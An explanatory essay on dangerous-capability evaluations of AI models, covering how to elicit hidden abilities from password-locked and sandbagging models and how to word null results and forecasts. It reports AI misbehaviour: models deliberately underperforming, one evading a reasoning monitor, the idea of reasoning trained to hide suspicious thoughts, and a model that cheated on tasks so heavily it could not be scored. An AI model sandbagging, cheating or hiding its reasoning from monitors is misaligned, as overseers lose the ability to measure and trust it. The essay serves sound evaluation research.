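Training models to stop refusing had unlocked hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it recovered nothing here, and most scores fell. This result should concern evaluators who rely on helpful-only models, because a model that no longer refuses openly might still underperform.

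### Reinforcement learning and internal edits

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover strongly locked abilities in biology and coding, while fine-tuning on correct examples recovered them quickly. Developers use reinforcement learning to estimate what attackers could get from a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A score that did not rise after reinforcement learning alone would be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though there is no evidence that gpt-oss resisted its training.

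Newer methods offer an alternative to fine-tuning by editing a model's internal states as it runs. Le and colleagues measured how those states differed between honest and sandbagging behaviour, then set the relevant part to its value during honest behaviour. Earlier steering methods only pushed the states in that direction, and Le and colleagues found that a partial push often had no effect because the model stopped sandbagging only past a certain threshold.

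On multiple-choice questions, their method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. It also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third. Results on code varied by model, and the method failed against circuit breaking.

The evidence is mixed on a simpler technique, adding random noise to the model's weights. It failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' models. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, it raised scores by about 9% on average when a model was sandbagging and about 4% when it wasn't, which is too small a difference to be a reliable sign of sandbagging.

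Le and colleagues achieved high recovery rates, but they measured the honest state of a password-locked model by giving it the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who had the password would not need a method of this kind. That paper instead writes the start of the model's answer, which partly recovers the hidden ability, and uses the result as a stand-in for honest behaviour.

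Making such edits also requires access to a model's weights, and evaluators with that access could usually fine-tune the model instead, according to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026). The edits may still be useful when evaluators have no good demonstrations for fine-tuning. Evaluators who can only prompt the model can use neither method.

### Real hidden abilities may be harder to find

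An elicitation method that fails to remove an artificial lock on a model's capabilities is clearly too weak, but passing this test is easier than passing the one evaluators care about.

Researchers usually add the lock late, by fine-tuning a finished model, and a little more fine-tuning may undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

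The hidden ability may also be unusually easy to bring out. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the strong model had recently been trained on the task, and the locked model had learned to reproduce the strong model's answers. A dangerous ability that a model picked up incidentally from its training data might be harder to bring out.

An artificial lock also produces fixed behaviour, whereas a model that underperforms for reasons of its own could change its behaviour. It might perform well on examples it recognises as training and still hold back elsewhere. But such a model might have to reason about when to underperform, and evaluators could see this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities and don't claim to know which is more likely.

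In December 2025, they thought models of the time probably couldn't hide sandbagging reliably unless trained to. OpenAI's later test of GPT-6 Astra makes that less reassuring, because Astra mostly evaded the monitor after only being told to.

The studies also cover few models and mostly tasks with clear right answers. Fine-tuning on one example brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers in the UK institute's final game, but by the same formula as before, no misses in two cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. Evaluators may also have no correct demonstration to train on if the task is open-ended, such as planning research, or if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person or model available to demonstrate it.

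Password-locked models were meant to test only for abilities that some prompt could reach. One reason to add a safety margin is that an evaluator might recover every locked ability and still miss what the same model could do with better tools or a very large fine-tuning run.

### Safety margins and forecasts

A safety margin allows for elicitation that the evaluator has not done, including methods that do not exist yet. In the invented task, an evaluator whose model solved 9 of 20 programs might expect better scaffolds to add three more within six months. The projected score would be 12, still below the threshold of 15. If the evaluator expected six more, the projected score would reach the threshold and the developer would need stronger safeguards.

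A margin of this kind suits gradual improvements in method. It offers little protection against a model that deliberately underperforms, because how far the model underperforms doesn't depend on how fast scaffolds improve. Cedar had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and imitated a model with 8 billion. An evaluator who added the usual margin to Cedar's score would have been estimating how well the smaller model would perform with better methods.

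Evaluators can base the margin on past gains. METR measured how much GPT-4 had improved as an agent through work done after its initial training. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, reports that OpenAI's work had added 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further changes to prompts and tools produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. This suggests that it may be hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it competently.

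Later cases show that this doesn't always hold. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4o before release, yet Palisade's changes to the scaffold nearly doubled the number of hacking tasks the model solved. But OpenAI's extra training and scaffolding methods barely improved gpt-oss on professional hacking challenges. The right margin depends heavily on how good the elicitation already was, and an evaluator who overestimates its quality will set the margin too low.

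Nobody appears to have published a clean comparison of such a margin with what later happened. METR had made a worst-case projection for OpenAI's models, but its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain to test it. Even precise estimates would not have shown how much more capability someone could elicit from the older model, because the projection was about OpenAI's next models, which also benefit from new training.

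Independent re-runs come closer, because they hold the model fixed. Google's re-run of Meta's buffer overflow tests found a gap larger than almost any margin Meta might have added. But Meta had made no forecast for Google to check. Researchers also tend to re-run tests where they suspect large gains, so re-runs probably exaggerate the typical gap.

To check this properly, the evaluator would record a forecast for one version of a model, keep that version, and retest it six months later with the best methods then available. In the invented example, a new score of 11 would be within the projected 12, while a score of 16 would mean that the margin had failed and the model had been above the threshold all along. Anthropic could have done this with Claude Opus 4.6, since its staff had predicted what three months of better scaffolding would achieve. Companies that must update their reports to the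 AI Office every six months could include this retest at modest extra cost.

One successful forecast would prove little. Even if ten independent forecasts all held, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula used for zero successes. Developers would have to pool their results to learn much faster.

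## How to word a claim that elicitation failed

An evaluator who has dealt with bad luck, weak methods and broken tests still has to word the null result. "The model cannot do it" is a broader claim than "the model did not do it" because it covers every prompt, scaffold and attacker, including future ones, rather than only some test runs.

### Four claims of increasing strength

The table orders the possible claims from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs the evidence for the ones above it as well as its own. The examples use the twenty invented practice programs, with a threshold of 15.

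| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not observe it" | A working test and a careful reading of the runs | The model solved 12 of 20 |
| "We did not elicit it with this effort" | A full record of the effort | Four engineers worked for four weeks and got 12 |
| "We expect no actor with these resources to elicit it by this date" | A profile of the attacker, a method that has found known hidden abilities, and a margin for later progress | No lone attacker with $1,000 will get 15 this year |
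| "The model cannot do it" | A reason why no method could work | Nobody will ever get 15 |

The first claim can be true after ten minutes of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has an example in its summary of the cyber tests: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Readers can't judge how reassuring that is unless they know how hard Anthropic looked for signs of this ability.

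The second claim is about the past, so a later success can't make it false. If another team gets the model to solve 16 programs next month, it will still be true that four engineers got it to solve only 12 in four weeks. Most careful null results support this claim, if the evaluators kept records. But we can't infer from it whether an attacker would do better.

People deciding on a release usually need the third claim, which is a forecast that others can check later. An example is the declaration in METR's 2024 guidelines that another team is unlikely to improve much on the score. Many failed attempts in a row are not enough to support such a forecast, because they only limit the role of luck under one set-up.

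The fourth claim is almost never warranted, except when the model plainly lacks something the task requires. For example, a model that accepts only text can't inspect a photograph. Even this holds only while the developer controls the model, because someone with the weights could add a component that processes images.

Evaluators often draw a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. For example, Meta used low scores on a single prompt in 2024 to predict that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattacks.

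### Declining to give an upper bound

METR stopped short of the third claim in September 2024, after testing OpenAI's o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. METR wrote in its summary that the models "did not exceed the capabilities of the best existing public model we've evaluated", but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR had good reasons for the second statement. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended. An evaluator in that position has measured only what its own elicitation achieved, which may be well below the model's limit.

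The first statement is slightly too strong. If METR could not put an upper bound on the models' capabilities, it could know only that they had scored no higher than another model, not that they were no more capable. METR probably meant this, since the same sentence begins by saying that it measured performance. But a reader who quoted only the part about capabilities would be making a claim that METR had declined to make.

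Someone deciding whether to release o1-preview would also have wanted to know how fast the score was rising and how much longer METR would have needed to establish an upper bound. "We could not upper-bound it" could mean that METR needed another week or more than another year.

### Conclusions that depend on the developer's word

METR went further with GPT-5 in August 2025 by making a forecast about models that OpenAI had not yet built. As METR later restated it, "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control.

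Part of the support for it came from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and that the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. An assurance here is a developer's statement about something that the evaluator can't see for itself. The argument then has this form:

1. METR's tests found that GPT-5's abilities were well below the level of concern.
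2. OpenAI assured METR of certain facts that make those tests trustworthy.
3. GPT-5 and similar models are therefore unlikely to pose these risks.

If the second premise is false, METR's test results stay the same but no longer support the conclusion. For example, METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, partly from an AI system's review of the model's written reasoning. The same review would be falsely reassuring if a developer had trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. Normally only the developer would know whether it had done this.

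An assurance also reflects only what the developer's staff know. They can honestly write "We are not aware of a technique that would raise the score" even if such a technique exists.

METR stated some of its conditions in its next report. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", that is, to what the model can access, how OpenAI built it or what its training rewards. Readers can see from this which changes would invalidate the comparison with GPT-5. But the phrase doesn't distinguish what METR observed from what OpenAI told it, and much of the training was visible only to OpenAI.

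METR also gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes around its estimate of 162 minutes for the model's time horizon. Ranges like this usually account for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs. They don't account for false premises, so if a premise is false, the true figure could be outside the range.

Listing each assurance separately would be clearer, with a note of who gave it, whether anyone checked it, and how the conclusion would be affected if it were wrong.

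### A conclusion without a usable measurement

In June 2026, METR had to report on a model that it could not measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold, so the estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
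| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR wrote that it did not consider "any of these numbers" a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to readings from a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots, which is a sensible reason to doubt the scale.

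METR published three estimates, which showed that the main uncertainty came from a choice about scoring. Its standard method gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the other two estimates were both above 40 hours. If METR had published only the standard estimate, readers would not have known about the other two.

METR still assessed the risk, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It believed that Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", and therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

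This conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't come from a failed attempt to elicit the ability, as METR made clear. Its two supports, scores from the developer and an argument from the trend, are also weaker evidence than a good measurement would have been. The trend argument assumes that Sol followed the trend, which is one of the things testing is meant to check.

"We do not believe it meets the threshold" is also ambiguous. It can mean that METR believes the model is below the threshold, or only that METR isn't convinced the model is above it. The context suggests the first meaning. Evaluators who mean this can avoid the ambiguity by writing "we believe it is below the threshold" and saying roughly how confident they are.

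Readers can overclaim on an evaluator's behalf too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol did not reach High in self-improvement, but METR's statement concerned only Critical. A model could reach High without reaching Critical, so METR's report doesn't confirm OpenAI's finding.

METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR also said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

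### When a developer can't rule a capability out

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, the same kind of admission METR had made about o1-preview. OpenAI declined to claim that Astra lacked the capability, but did not claim that Astra had it.

The difference was that the admission had consequences under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions in all agentic uses, including training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

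The wording became firmer as the evidence grew. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the second phrase below.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording on Critical | Evidence OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| August 7th | "cannot rule out" | A few days of internal tests, and expert assessments |
| August 18th | "may meet" | Preliminary evidence |
| September 1st | "meets" | More benchmarks, and expert-led tests against well-protected software |

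By September, Astra had scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it also built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, which is closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's final claim was that Astra has the ability "with the right tools and access". That qualification belongs in positive findings as well as null results, so that readers know the ability depends on the set-up.

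Anthropic used similar wording a year earlier. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them.

### A threshold cleared by comparison

Anthropic made a firmer claim about Claude Opus 5.5 in a September 2026 summary on its Transparency Hub. It concluded that the model "does not cross the threshold for novel weapons capabilities", known as CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026).

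Anthropic explains the finding by describing weaknesses that experts found while testing the model:

- it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas;
- it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers;
- it made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

This is more useful than a bare score because a reader can ask whether better elicitation would remove each weakness. The reliance on abstracts might be a fixable habit, and under METR's guidelines the evaluator would probably need to try to fix it. The lack of new ideas looks harder to fix. The unnoticed errors would matter less to an attacker with expert staff, but the errors count here because CB-2 concerns whether the model can replace those experts.

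Anthropic summarised the finding in two slightly different ways. In the system card, it wrote that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which leaves open that the model improved on others. On the Transparency Hub, it wrote that the model did not improve on "the weaknesses". Anthropic had listed poor strategic judgement as a weakness of Mythos 5.1 but did not list it for Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have left it out for brevity, or the model's strategic judgement may have improved.

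Uncertainty can also disappear when one model's result depends on another's. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The summaries for Opus 5.5, which performed similarly, don't mention that uncertainty. Anthropic then concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 was, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 was below it because those models were.

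If Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5.5 in every relevant way, anyone who is 90% confident that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold should be at least 90% confident that Haiku 5.5 is too. That inference isn't perfect, since Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test. It is riskier to infer from Mythos 5.1's result that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold. The two are about equally capable, so small differences could put one above the threshold and the other below. The claim about Opus 5.5 should therefore be at least as cautious as the claim about Mythos 5.1.

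Critics differ on how much this matters. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi thought it reasonable to conclude that Opus 5 was below a threshold because Mythos 5, which was similarly capable, was also below it. He objected more to Anthropic's autonomy tests, which had become too easy for the models, leaving the company "going on vibes".

The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to cover assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic reworded it so that a model reaches it only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording requires more than assistance. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was below CB-2. Those two findings are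 compatible under the new wording but harder to reconcile under the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to this threshold and to the one for automated AI research among its policy changes. A claim that a model is below a threshold therefore needs to identify which version of the threshold was used.

Anthropic worded its finding on AI research better. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from the company's real engineering problems, and Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Readers can see how far the model is from that score and what result would have worried the company. METR's outside testing agreed with the finding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, but the summaries cite no outside check of the finding on novel weapons.

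### What a sound statement contains

A reader needs eleven pieces of information to judge a null result:

| Part of the statement | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Capability and task | Whether the test resembles the harm in question |
| Model version and safeguards | Whether the result applies to the released model, and whether refusals lowered it |
| Methods | Whether the evaluators missed a known technique |
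| People and hours | How much work went into those methods |
| Token budget and attempts | What an attacker would pay for the same runs, and how much luck could matter |
| Best partial success | How close the model came |
| Trend when work stopped | Whether more effort would probably have raised the score |
| Reference attacker | Whose abilities the evaluators tried to match |
| Known untried methods | Where to look for a higher score |
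| Who checked it | How much depends on somebody's word |
| Expiry date | When to stop relying on the result |

None of the statements examined above includes all eleven items. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol covers the model version, METR's access and METR's independence well. METR tested both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. But the post doesn't give staff hours, a token budget or an expiry date.

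Evaluators probably leave out partial success more often than they should, because many tests score a near success as zero. A model that completes every step of an attack except the last gets the same score as one that never started. The near success is much more worrying, since one better tool might be enough for the model to finish the attack.

The claim that elicitation failed has an expiry date because methods may improve and prices may fall. The claim can expire on an event instead of a date, such as a leak of the model's weights.

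### Rewriting an overclaim

This example is an illustration, and no evaluator wrote either version. The first is an overclaim:

> Our testing shows that the model cannot exploit software flaws.

A sound version would be much longer:

> In June, four engineers spent 600 hours trying to make version 2.1 of our model exploit the flaws in 20 small practice programs. They used a variant that does not refuse, and tried 40 prompts, three scaffolds and fine-tuning on separate programs. With ten attempts per program and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the best set-up solved 12. In three more, the model found the flaw but could not use it. The score was still rising by about one program with each doubling of the token budget. We expect that nobody working alone, with $1,000 and no access to the weights, will get the model to solve 15 before December 31st. We did not try reinforcement learning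 or scaffolds that run several copies of the model. An outside team read our development records and 100 transcripts but ran no tests. This statement expires on December 31st, or earlier if the weights leak or a new scaffold greatly improves results on similar tasks.

The first paragraph contains the first two claims on the ladder, and the second contains the third. Readers can also use the statement to check the forecast. If the score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 15 at 400 million tokens per attempt, when each attempt would cost about $80 at the UK institute's average price. Even if the attacker succeeded on the first attempt at each of 15 programs, the runs would cost $1,200, more than the attacker has.

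That leaves little room for error. If prices halved, the same runs would cost $600, and the forecast would depend mainly on the attacker's lack of skill. A reader might reasonably ask the developer for an earlier expiry date or stronger safeguards. The original sentence gave readers no basis for such a request because it contained nothing they could check.

An evaluator with room for only one sentence could write, "Four engineers got the model to solve 12 of 20 tasks in a month, three short of our threshold, and the score was still rising."

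### Do the qualifications make results useless?

Someone who has to approve or delay a release might object that two paragraphs of conditions don't answer the question, and for some qualifications they would be right. In their joint report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time". They also told readers not to treat the findings as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. These caveats are accurate, but they would apply to almost any evaluation, so they don't help readers distinguish a strong null result from a weak one.

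A sound statement gives conditions specific enough to change a decision. In the example, the forecast about an attacker without the model's weights would be irrelevant if the developer planned to publish them, but it might be enough for a three-month trial with vetted customers.

The decision can still be simple. Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model crosses its threshold for help with known weapons. It treats its recent models as if they do and applies the safeguards. By writing "we treat it as", a developer can tell staff what to do without claiming that the tests settled the matter.

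Long statements have a drawback, because readers and journalists shorten them. Many reports of Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 left out the name of the scaffold. Evaluators can make such omissions less likely by putting the most important condition in the same sentence as the score. Evaluators can also abuse qualifications. A company that lists an easy, well-known technique as untried is being honest, but it should have tried the technique before release.

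### Can't anyone say "cannot rule out" about any model?

If tests can never prove that a model lacks an ability, then strictly speaking nobody can rule out any ability in any model, even a small one from 2019. The phrase "cannot rule out" would then give no information about a particular model, and a policy based on it would require the strongest safeguards for every model.

The phrase becomes useful once a developer decides how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose that safeguards cost C, and that without them a dangerous ability would cause harm L, which the safeguards would prevent. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, the safeguards are worth their cost when p × L is greater than C, or:

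p > C / L

If the safeguards cost $10 million and the harm would be $10 billion, the developer should apply them whenever p is above 0.1%. "We cannot rule it out" then means "we cannot get the probability below 0.1%". The small model from 2019 is well below that threshold, because nobody had a serious reason to suspect it was dangerous.

For a leading model, the objection is partly right. If a reader starts with a 20% suspicion, a null result brings it below 0.1% only if the evaluator's method finds at least 99.6% of hidden abilities. To show this, an evaluator would need about 750 trial models without a miss, and published studies have used far fewer. Under this standard, "cannot rule out" will be the normal finding for any model that people have good reason to worry about. The policy is still working as intended, since the harm would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguards. But nobody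 knows C, L or p precisely, and a developer that wants to avoid safeguards can choose convenient values.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is also informative when it marks a change. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity rather than Critical, so readers could tell from its wording for Astra that something was different. That wording also led to further tests, which produced a definite answer 25 days later. A developer that still "cannot rule out" a capability after a year, and hasn't said what evidence would settle the question, deserves more suspicion.

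Assuming the worst can also save work. Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 as having crossed CB-1, its lower weapons threshold, and used only automated tests of the model's weapons-related abilities. Anthropic was going to apply the safeguards anyway, so precise elicitation would have changed little.

This approach is hardest at the highest thresholds, where suitable safeguards may be very expensive or may not exist, and "cannot rule out" could mean no release. The developer then has the strongest reason to claim that the model is below the threshold, so readers have the most reason to check the wording. Anthropic partly addressed this problem with Opus 5.5 by restricting access to biology research abilities that could serve harmful as well as useful purposes, even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. If that judgement is wrong, the restrictions should limit the harm.
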